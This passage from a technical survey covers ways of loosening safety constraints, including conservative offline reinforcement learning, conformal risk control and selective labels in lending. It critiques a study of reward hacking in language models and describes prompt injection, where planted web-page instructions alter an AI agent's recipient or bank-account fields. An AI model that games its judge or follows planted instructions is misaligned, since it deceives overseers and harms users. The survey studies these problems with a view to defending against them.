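Here *w* is the weight on a recorded sequence, π is the new policy, μ is the policy that produced the records and *H* is the number of steps. The estimate is right on average, but Jiang and Xie show that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with *H*. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always chooses the first. With 20 steps, only about one recorded sequence in a million matches the new policy, and all the others get zero weight. Methods that estimate a value for each situation can avoid this, but they need records of the situations the new policy will encounter and the actions it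 will take there, and they need assumptions about the shape of the value function.

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that designers can't realistically tune the amount of pessimism, or how closely a new policy should follow the old one, because they would have to know at what point their evaluation stops being reliable. It proposes letting the user adjust the setting while the system runs. The user can see the consequences, but their early adjustments are experiments on a live system.

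Published results can make tuning pessimism look easier than it is. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the settings of several earlier algorithms. In one, the weight on imitating the data ranges from 0.0005 to 1, a factor of 2,000. Another uses between 5 and 200 critics and relies on the lowest estimate, so adding critics makes it more pessimistic. A common objection is that researchers choose such settings by testing candidates in the simulator and keeping the best. If so, the scores show how well an algorithm works after someone has found the right settings through live trials, which a hospital with only its records could not run.

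A small live trial can be much more useful than further analysis of old data. If the hospital gave B to 100 more patients, the standard error of B's average would fall to about 0.04. If B's true average were only 0.55, those patients would lose a total of 5 points of recovery compared with receiving A. The next 10,000 patients would lose 500 points if the hospital switched to B and its true average were 0.55, or 1,500 if the hospital stayed with A and B's true average were 0.75. When even a small trial is too dangerous, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises designers with poor data coverage to report a range for the policy's value and wait for more data before deploying it.

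### Loosening with an anchor

Some systems begin learning offline and continue after deployment. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that excess pessimism can make such an agent forget what it has learned, even though one might expect new data to correct the pessimism before it does much harm.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot arm offline to pick up and place an object, then let it practise. With conservative Q-learning, performance fell as soon as practice began, and the agent needed many trials to regain its initial performance. Its learned values had been far below the true ones, and performance recovered as they rose to a realistic level.

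Suppose the agent's policy is worth 0.60, but pessimism has lowered the agent's estimate of that value to 0.10. During practice, the agent tries a poor action and finds that it is worth 0.30. The agent switches to this action because 0.30 is higher than its estimate for the existing policy, even though that policy is actually better.

The solution in Cal-QL is to stop lowering values once they reach the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. In the first term of the conservative objective, it replaces $Q(s,a)$ for the policy's own actions with

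$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the reference policy's value. If that is 0.50 in the example, the estimate for the agent's policy should stay at 0.50 or above, and the action worth 0.30 no longer looks attractive. An action worth 0.55 could still mislead the agent, but that mistake would cost much less.

Nakamoto and colleagues call this property calibration, although it only sets a floor and does not require predictions to match outcomes. This way of loosening pessimism has a clear justification, because the designer can estimate the floor from recorded rewards without guessing about untried actions, and the method removes only the pessimism below the floor. The floor is not strictly guaranteed with a neural network, and the designer still has to choose α.

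In 2023, Cal-QL beat the best existing methods on 9 of 11 robot manipulation and navigation tasks. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested it on simulated walking and running robots, where it scored lower than a method that learned from scratch, without offline data. After 100,000 steps of practice, Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and the other method averaged 71.9, on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and an expert earns 100.

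Cal-QL's average score varied widely between datasets. When the data included expert behaviour, it averaged about 105, more than the study's new method. When the data came from random behaviour, it averaged only 10. One likely reason is that the value of a random policy is a very low floor, which leaves most of the excess pessimism in place. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, though, because both the new method and the one that learned from scratch also built a model of the environment, which lets them learn more from each step.

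### From pessimism to optimism as data arrive

An agent that can keep learning has a reason to try B even if B is probably worse, because the result will improve later decisions. The standard way to encourage this is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's value, whereas pessimism subtracts a penalty. In the hospital example, an optimistic agent always starts with B.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) show in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that whether pessimism or optimism is better depends on how long the agent will be in use. They study repeated choices among a fixed set of actions, where each choice affects only the immediate reward. Pessimism has better guarantees against doing worse than the old policy when the data cover the actions unevenly and little time remains. If the agent will make many more choices than there are records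 in the data, optimism has better guarantees, even when measured against the old policy.

Their algorithm uses an exploration budget to switch between the optimistic and pessimistic choices. At each round, it calculates how far its total reward might fall below a safe benchmark if it makes the optimistic choice. It makes that choice if the budget can cover the shortfall, and the pessimistic one otherwise. The budget grows with the number of rounds, and its size also depends on a parameter α, which is unrelated to the weight in conservative Q-learning.

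Applied to the hospital's data, with α at 0.1 and an error rate that Sentenac and colleagues give as typical, the algorithm behaves very differently over 10 and 1,000 patients:

| Patients still to treat | Possible shortfall from trying B once | Budget | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 18.5 | B |

With 10 patients, the budget never becomes large enough and the agent gives A to all of them. The same ten records of B can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on how many patients the agent will treat, which isn't recorded in the dataset.

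The guarantee is fairly weak for a dataset of this size. For 1,000 patients, it ensures with 99.8% probability that the average score falls no more than about 0.20 below the old policy's 0.60. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, but a hospital could hardly approve the change based on the guarantee alone.

The 2026 study that tested Cal-QL uses a different method, HiP3, which postpones the choice of weight. It trains a pool of policies offline, some optimistic and some pessimistic, and chooses among them with live data. In a preliminary experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the robot practised the task it had trained on, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the task's physics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

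HiP3 first ranks the policies in live trials and keeps the best few. At each later step, it chooses one of them according to the current situation and trains only that one. It averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, where Cal-QL averaged 44.3 and the method that learned from scratch averaged 59.4. A version with a single policy did worse on all 12 changed tasks. On average, HiP3's most-used policy accounted for only 42% of the steps, which suggests that no single level of pessimism was right throughout.

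Live ranking requires trials beyond the 100,000 practice steps, but HiP3 doesn't depend on those extra trials. On four of the changed tasks, it averaged 82.1 with live ranking and 78.4 with off-policy evaluation. This is encouraging for designers who can't run trials before deployment, although the later practice could have compensated for a poor ranking. HiP3's performance still drops at the start of practice. The experiments measured only reward, so they don't show how much harm such a drop would cause in a system with a safety limit.

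### Does conservative training make reward hacking worse?

Designers would have a strong argument for loosening conservative training if it made a system less safe after deployment. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim to have found this effect in language models. They focus on reward hacking, where a model earns a higher score from a learned judge without getting better at the task.

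The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A conservatism setting controlled how close it stayed to the original model, and they tried values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems while three smaller models scored its answers, and compared these scores with the share of answers that were correct. Their measure of total damage from reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

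The paper reports the trend as statistically significant, but three results fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six, so an exact test of the order can't give a p-value below 1/6. The paper also gives no standard errors, although it recommends that future studies repeat each setting at least three times.

The damage measure also has problems. It adds up the periods when the judges' score is ahead of the true score, with each measured relative to its starting value. For most of the training, the difference was negative, meaning the true score was ahead, the opposite of reward hacking. In the least conservative run it reached about −3 million, which could happen if the first accuracy check found no correct answers, because the formula divides by the starting score plus a tiny constant. The three runs may therefore be on such different scales that their damage figures aren't comparable.

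Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied, which leaves the model fewer ways to improve honestly. But entropy, their measure of variety, was 0.81 to 0.82 in all three versions before practice, and it rose slightly during practice in the most conservative one. The proof in their appendix also shows entropy increasing with conservatism, although the paper presents it as proof of the reverse. The conservatism setting also changed a penalty during practice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier training.

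The idea could still be right. A better test would use at least five settings, repeat each several times and keep the practice phase identical. Five results would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 120. Until someone runs that test, Cal-QL's experiments are a better reason to avoid excessive pessimism, because they traced the lost performance to values that were measurably too low.

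### Accepting a new cost limit at deployment

Other methods let the operator choose the limit after training. The agent learns from records labelled with the total cost that followed, and the operator specifies the acceptable cost at deployment. Raising this limit loosens the constraint without retraining, but it doesn't correct any bias, because the operator is only accepting more harm. The operator also needs to know whether the agent stays within the limit.

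Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks with a cost limit of 10. Their method, SDGD, takes the limit as an input, generates a sequence of future actions all at once, and then adjusts that sequence towards higher reward. They compared it with several earlier methods. CAPS switches between policies trained in advance, CCAC gives the limit to both the policy and its critics, and CDT predicts each action from a target reward and a target cost.

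| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 38 | Average cost, as a multiple of the limit | Average reward (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| CAPS | 21 | 1.66 | 0.35 |
| CCAC | 20 | 5.38 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 16 | 2.61 | 0.41 |

SDGD clearly keeps to the limit best, and it gets about as much reward as CAPS. In the two tasks where it failed, though, its costs were 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit. On four tasks, Chen and colleagues also raised the limit to 20 and 30, and the same trained model stayed within each limit while getting more reward. In another test, it adapted when the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within a single run.

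In SDGD's training data, high reward often came with high cost, so adjusting a plan towards reward also pushed it over the cost limit. Chen and colleagues countered this by giving a large negative reward to any recorded plan that caused harm in its first few steps, which explains part of SDGD's success. Without this penalty, stronger adjustments towards reward broke the limit.

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved CDT by adding a penalty for cost and giving more weight to safe, successful records. They tested a single trained policy at three cost limits on each of 34 tasks. Its average cost was 0.95, 0.68 and 0.71 times the limit in the three groups of tasks, but it exceeded the limit on five individual tasks, and its cost was more than twice the limit on two of them. The policy may also have exceeded the strictest limit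 on tasks it passed, because each result is an average over all three limits. For example, costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 times the limit would pass with an average of 0.93.

Their theory helps explain such failures. It bounds the gap between the requested and actual results by a quantity proportional to

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

where ε measures how random the environment is, *H* is the number of steps and $\alpha_F$ is the smallest share of records, from any starting point, with the requested combination of reward and cost. If that share falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bound becomes more than 80 times as large. An operator who asks for high reward at low cost may therefore get neither if the records contain few examples of both. As stated, the theorem limits only how far the actual cost can fall *below* the request, whereas a safety guarantee would have to limit how far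 it can rise above it.

The operator should therefore test every limit in a simulator or in supervised trials before making it available. An agent that keeps to a limit of 10 may not keep to 20, because it will be imitating a different and perhaps much smaller set of records. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes off-policy estimates of cost as highly unstable, so they are not a reliable substitute for these tests.

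## Setting the new limit with a statistical guarantee

An operator who tests every limit before offering it still has to decide which limits to try and what counts as a pass. Several statistical methods let the operator make these decisions using labelled cases (those whose true outcome someone has checked). Each method provides a mathematical guarantee about the harm the new limit will let through, but the guarantee rests on assumptions that are easy to break when loosening a constraint.

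### Subtracting a bias that is itself an estimate

The simplest way to loosen a constraint is to measure its bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to do this when a model has scored a huge number of cases but people have labelled only a few. They average the scores of the *N* unlabelled cases and subtract the average error on the *n* labelled ones:

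$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(\tilde x_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

Here *s* is the score, and *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. The second term, called the rectifier, is the estimated bias.

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of the requests to an online service are harmful. Reviewers label 1,000 requests and find that the predictions are 1.0 point too high on average, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The corrected rate is 2.0%. If there are so many unlabelled requests that their average is practically exact, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

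$$2.0\%+1.645\times 0.3\%\approx 2.5\%$$

A designer who wants 95% confidence can therefore lower the estimate from 3% to 2.5%, which corrects for only half of the estimated bias. The designer keeps the other half as a margin, like the one European banks add when they correct a data error. With four times as many labels, the standard error would halve and the designer could correct for about three quarters of the estimated bias.

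The predictions are useful even though they are biased. From the labels alone, a harm rate of 2% would have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points and an upper bound of 2.7%. Adding the predictions improves precision here as much as about 1,200 extra labels would, because their errors vary less than the outcomes do. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the method less efficient but don't invalidate it. Very noisy predictions can make the interval wider than it would be with labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting that automatically reduces their weight.

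The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, and the model must not have been trained on the labelled ones, since its errors on them would look too small. The estimate of the bias is less certain near the limit than it is overall. If only 100 of the 1,000 labelled requests score between the old limit and the proposed one, and the errors there vary as much as elsewhere, the standard error for that range is about 0.95 points. An estimated bias of 1.0 point would then be compatible with no bias, and the designer couldn't safely loosen the limit.

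### Conformal risk control

A designer can also choose the limit directly, without estimating the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from *n* labelled cases, a budget α for the average loss, and a loss for each case that depends on the limit. For a safety constraint, the loss $L_i(t)$ can be 1 if case *i* is harmful and passes at limit *t*, and 0 otherwise. If cases pass when their score is at or below the limit, the designer picks the highest limit on a preset list that satisfies

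$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 represents the next case, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The formula assumes the worst about it.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the *n* labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable, but last year's requests and tomorrow's may not be. The proof has three steps:

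1. Imagine that the designer already knows the new case's outcome and finds the highest limit at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. This ideal limit depends on the set of cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal limit is at most α.
2. The real designer doesn't know the outcome and counts it as a loss of 1. This can only make the total larger, so the real limit is never higher than the ideal one.
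3. Lowering the limit never increases the loss. The expected loss at the real limit is therefore also at most α.

With 499 labelled cases and a budget of 2%, the number of harmful cases that pass, plus 1, must be at most 2% of 500, which is 10, so at most 9 may pass. With a budget of 0.1%, the extra 1 alone exceeds the budget unless *n* + 1 is at least 1,000, so the designer needs at least 999 labelled cases even if none of them is harmful. With fewer, no limit qualifies and the system has to block everything.

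A constant bias has no effect on this calculation, because the limit depends only on how the scores rank the cases. The method also leaves little of the budget unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and under a mild condition on the scores, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(*n* + 1), which is 1.6% in the example. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any rule with this kind of guarantee, again assuming exchangeability.

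### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2% is a share of all cases, including those the constraint blocks. If 250 of the 499 cases pass and 9 of those are harmful, then 3.6% of the passing cases are harmful. A designer might prefer to control the share of passing cases that are harmful, but that share can fall as the limit rises, which breaks the third step of the proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that a loss that moves in only one direction makes the choice of limit stable, meaning roughly that one extra case changes the limit very little. The second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. A designer who can establish stability in some other way therefore still gets a guarantee.

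The method also raises the limit until the budget runs out, without checking whether the cases near the limit are worth their risk. If the service attracts many more harmless requests, the harmful share falls and the method allows a higher limit, although a request at that limit is as dangerous as before. A lender that accepts only applicants whose true risk is at most 10% would need to check the risk at the limit separately.

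An acceptable average can also hide a dangerously high rate in one group, as it did with the heart risk scores. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act by filling in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may change some of these fields. If a group makes up a share *p* of all cases, an overall harm budget of α allows a harm rate of up to α/*p* within that group. Fields that set where an action goes, such as a recipient or a bank account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% budget could permit harmful changes in about 8% of them. In one test with an overall budget of 10%, the overall rate was only 2.9%, but every recipient or account field that an attacker had targeted got through.

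Rahman and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of field. With 145 to 531 labelled recipient and account fields per model, they could use a budget of 1%, and the observed rates were between 0.0% and 0.3%. The score in this test had access to the attacker's text, which a real system would not have. The agents also became less useful, scoring 9% to 15% on the study's measure, whereas some methods with a single limit reached 43% by letting more attacks through. For passwords and other credentials, they had at most 22 labelled fields, and the smallest budget the formula could support averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled credentials with other rare fields. The guarantee then covers the pool as a whole, so credentials could still do worse than the rest of it.

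The formula also needs outcomes for cases that the old constraint blocked, and the lender has none for applicants who score between 10% and 13%. If the lender left these applicants out, its data would contain no defaults in that range, and the increase would automatically satisfy the formula. The lender has to get those outcomes another way before it can use the method.

Finally, the population may change. Suppose a new kind of attack, which the score rates as harmless, grows to 1% of requests. All of these attacks pass, so the share of requests that are harmful and pass rises from 2% to about 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general bound on such damage, but it adds the total variation distance between the old and new populations (the largest difference in any event's probability) once for every labelled case. With 499 cases, even a distance of 0.0001 raises the bound from 2% to 7%.

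If the mix of cases changes but the risk of each kind of case stays the same, the designer can correct for the change by giving more weight to labelled cases of the kinds that are becoming more common. This works if the designer knows the correct weights, which is rare when outside events cause the change.

### Limits that hold with high probability

As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the expected loss averages over both the labelled sample and the new case. But a designer draws one sample and may use the resulting limit for months. Suppose the 499 cases are independent and the limit is just below the score of the tenth harmful case. Across samples, the true rate of harmful cases that pass averages 2.0%, but it exceeds 2% in 46% of samples and 2.8% in one in ten.

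Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments with conformal risk control show a similar spread. In one, a model had to outline growths in images of the gut while missing no more than 10% of their area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it probably exceeded 10% in more than 40% of the splits.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee. The designer chooses an error level δ, such as 10%, and the true risk is within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. For each candidate limit, the designer calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few harmful cases pass if the true rate were over the budget. The limit qualifies if the p-value is small enough.

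Testing many limits makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the designer would normally have to require a much smaller p-value for each. The designer can avoid this by testing the limits in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, if the designer chose the order before looking at the data. The table compares the methods, using an exact binomial test for the p-values.

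| Method | Harmful cases that may pass, out of 499, with a 2% budget | Labelled cases needed for a 0.1% budget if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 999 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order, 90% probability | 5 | 2,302 |
| Learn then Test, 100 limits with a standard correction for multiple tests, 90% probability | 1 | 6,905 |

A team that draws a new sample and resets its limit every week can rely on a guarantee that holds on average, because good and bad samples will tend to cancel out. A team that sets the limit only once has no later samples to offset a bad one, so it should probably use the stronger guarantee despite its drawbacks. Learn then Test also works with losses that can fall as the limit rises, but it requires independent cases from one population, so it protects no better against a shift in that population.

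### A limit that adjusts itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the population. Their method adjusts a working error level $\alpha_t$ after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A higher working level means a looser limit. The method was designed for prediction intervals, but an error could also be a harmful case that passes. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) extends the method to any bounded loss.

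With a target of 2% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each case without a miss raises the working level by 0.0001 and each miss lowers it by 0.0049, so one miss cancels 49 cases without one. The average error rate is certain to approach the target however the population changes, but it can take a long time. If the working level starts at 2%, the average after *T* cases is within 197/*T* of the target, so after 10,000 cases it could still be almost 4%.

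Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move. It stayed close to its target even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed. Another advantage for safety constraints is that the adjustment needs outcomes only for the cases that pass, because a blocked case can't be a miss.

But the method loosens the constraint whenever nothing goes wrong, and European regulators do not accept a quiet period as a reason to lower a bank's margin. In the example, 9,800 cases in a row without a miss would raise the working level from 2% to 100%, and the constraint would block nothing. If an attack then began, it could take about 200 misses to bring the level back to zero, though the constraint would start blocking some attacks before then. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee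 as a weaker one that holds only on average over the stream of data, so it can hold even when a burst of harm follows a long quiet period. The method suits constraints where each miss does little harm and is discovered quickly.

### Conformal Policy Control

An agent that changes its own behaviour shifts the distribution of its data, but the change in behaviour is known exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide how far an agent may move from a policy that is already safe. The agent has a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is within the budget, and records of what happened when it used that policy. It also has an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that is expected to earn more reward but has never been run.

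The agent can estimate the risk of any candidate policy by importance sampling, which gives more weight to records of actions that the candidate would take more often. If the agent does this for many candidates and deploys the boldest one that looks safe, it will tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated by chance, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

Prinster and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a line from safe to bold. They limit how much likelier than the safe policy the optimised one may make any action:

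$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the situation, *a* is the action and β is the bound on the likelihood ratio. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the safe policy chooses among actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the optimised policy with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. A and B are harmless, but C causes harm 20% of the time, which the agent doesn't know. It has 1,000 records from the safe policy, including 10 of C, and 2 of those ended in harm. The budget is 2%.

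| β | Chance of A, B and C | True risk | Cautious estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (safe policy) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 50%, 45%, 5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 33%, 60%, 7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 22%, 67%, 11% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 60 (optimised policy) | 10%, 30%, 60% | 12% | 17% |

The last column uses a weighted version of the conformal formula. If $w_i$ is the weight of record *i* and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight that the next case could have, the estimate is

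$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i+w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}$$

As before, the formula assumes that the next case is harmful. That assumption now adds more as the policy gets bolder, from 0.1 points for the safe policy, whose weights are all 1, to 1.1 points at a β of 5, where each record of C has a weight of 11. The extra caution is sensible because the estimate at a β of 5 depends heavily on ten records.

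The agent then raises β step by step from the smallest value, moving toward bolder policies, and stops before the first value at which the estimated risk exceeds the budget. In the example, it stops at about 2. It doesn't skip ahead to a bolder policy that passes, because the estimated risk can rise and fall as β increases and a later value may pass by luck. If even the smallest β fails, the agent keeps the safe policy. It can apply the chosen β without retraining, by drawing actions from one of the two policies and rejecting some at random.

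Prinster and colleagues prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record replaces another. With a budget of 2% and an ε of 1%, the guarantee is about 3%. The example would do much worse. Without one of the two harmful records, the search would have continued to a β of about 4.5, more than twice as far. The guarantee is therefore least helpful when harm is rare and the records are few, which is common in safety problems.

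They tested their methods on three tasks:

- **Medical answers.** A filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This tested a related rule for choosing a limit, which uses the same search from safe to bold. It kept the average loss within the budget at every level they tried. It also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and an older conformal method, and often many more.
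- **Choosing training data.** A model selected which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, while an artificial rule made some records off limits. The method held violations to the target of 20%, and the model's prediction error still fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With a budget above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

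These results support the claim that a constraint can help an agent explore, but an infeasible sequence here only wastes a test. A budget of 60% would be unacceptable if violations caused real harm. The method also requires that the kinds of situations the agent meets stay the same and that the safe policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses. First, the proof assumes exact weights, but these take far too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the original method approximates them without showing how the error affects the guarantee. Second, the guarantee again holds only on average. The paper's alternative estimates how far the records might understate the risk of the worst-affected candidate, and adds that amount to every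 candidate's estimated risk. Any candidate that still passes is safe with high probability, however the agent chooses among them.

In 1,000 random splits of the data for the medical task, the method kept the loss within the budget with high probability and was much less conservative than Learn then Test. However, the guarantee is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. Another experiment, on breast cancer diagnosis, started with 50 cases, and the theory gives no definite guarantee for a sample that small.

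### Recent uses in AI agents and industrial plants

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and actions above the limit go to a second model, which can stop the agent, ask it to reconsider or ask the user to confirm. One set of tests used 1,075 calibration cases and a 5% budget, so the limit could let through at most 52 harmful actions among those cases. The formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, but the paper interprets a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own are harmful. With that budget, if half of the proposals exceed the limit, up to 2% of the actions the agent takes on its own could be harmful.

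CORA correctly handled 79.8% of 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, compared with 44.4% for the same agent without CORA, but its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. Its false alarm rate was 19.2% on these tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones. People wrote the tasks separately from the calibration data, so the tasks are a fair test of whether the method works in new situations, but the guarantee doesn't formally cover them.

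The choice of loss can matter more than the limit. If an agent leaks private data in one step of every 50-step run, only 2% of its steps are harmful, even though every run contains a leak. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) compares counting harmful steps with counting runs that contain any harm, using 984 recorded runs from each of two language models. Setting the limit by the share of harmful steps kept that share within the budget, but not the share of runs with harm. At three of the four settings shown, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no safeguard (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

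Yu and colleagues then counted a run as harmful if anything harmful happened before the safeguard stopped it. With 492 runs for calibration and 492 for testing, average harm stayed within every budget they showed, but at strict budgets the safeguard stopped almost every run. They could calculate these results from recordings because their safeguard does nothing until it stops the agent. A safeguard that issues warnings or lets the agent try again would change what the agent does next, so calibrating it would require new runs.

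In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) treat a whole policy, here a controller for an industrial plant, as one case. They predict how often a new controller will fail and add a margin based on the prediction errors for 500 other controllers. If the total is at most 5%, the plant may use the new controller. If the prediction alone is above 5%, they reject it. Otherwise the plant stays with a conventional controller until there is better evidence.

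In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative highlighted, and the method reached a definite decision on 88.6% of controllers. The guarantee assumes that the new controller is exchangeable with the 500 in the calibration set. An engineering team that trains fifty controllers and submits the one with the best predictions would break this assumption. When operating conditions differed from the specification by 10%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration on recent data reduced the last figure to 9.2%, still about twice the original rate.

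## Collecting outcomes from cases the constraint used to block

All the methods for setting a new limit need labelled cases from beyond the old one. The lender lacks these because it never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that the constraint let through. The lender can try to infer the missing outcomes, or it can approve some of the people it would normally refuse and observe whether they repay.

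### Why more data on accepted cases doesn't help

The problem arises wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker later finds out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Doctors have known a version of this problem as verification bias since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as the error that arises when only selected patients get the test that settles the diagnosis.

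Lenders rarely find out how large the gap is, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures it with data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% went at least three months without paying. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused, and 66% of them went that long without paying. Since Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would probably have failed to pay.

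A lender that looks only at accepted applicants can therefore greatly underestimate how many loans will go bad. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model on past borrowers and estimated that about 1% of its loans would go bad. When the same model chose borrowers from the whole population, about 21% did. More records of accepted borrowers would have reduced the estimate's margin of error but not its bias.

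### Reject inference

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes statistically, which they call reject inference. The simplest version trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to guess which refused applicants would have defaulted, and then trains a new model on everyone. It usually relies on two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, which means that the lender's decisions depended only on information in its records:

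$$P(\text{accepted}\mid x,y)=P(\text{accepted}\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the recorded information and *y* is whether the person would default. The assumption fails if a loan officer refuses someone for a reason that isn't in the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview. Refused applicants are then riskier than accepted applicants with the same records.

The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both assumptions to get exact answers. A strict limit violates overlap where the lender wants to loosen it, since nobody with a score of 12% had any chance of a loan. This is probably one reason why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections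 often fail even when the records contain everything that mattered. Reweighting, for example, gives more influence to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, which is impossible if no accepted applicants resemble them.

The remaining option is to extrapolate from the cases the constraint allowed. If borrowers with scores of 6%, 8% and 10% defaulted 3%, 5% and 7% of the time, a straight line predicts a 10% default rate at a score of 13%. That may well be right, but it doesn't account for the identity fraudsters the old limit kept out, because none of them are in the data.

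Kozodoi and colleagues compared several forms of reject inference on Monedo's random sample. They trained a model with each method and measured the share of bad loans it would accept, averaged over policies that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Accepted loans that went bad |
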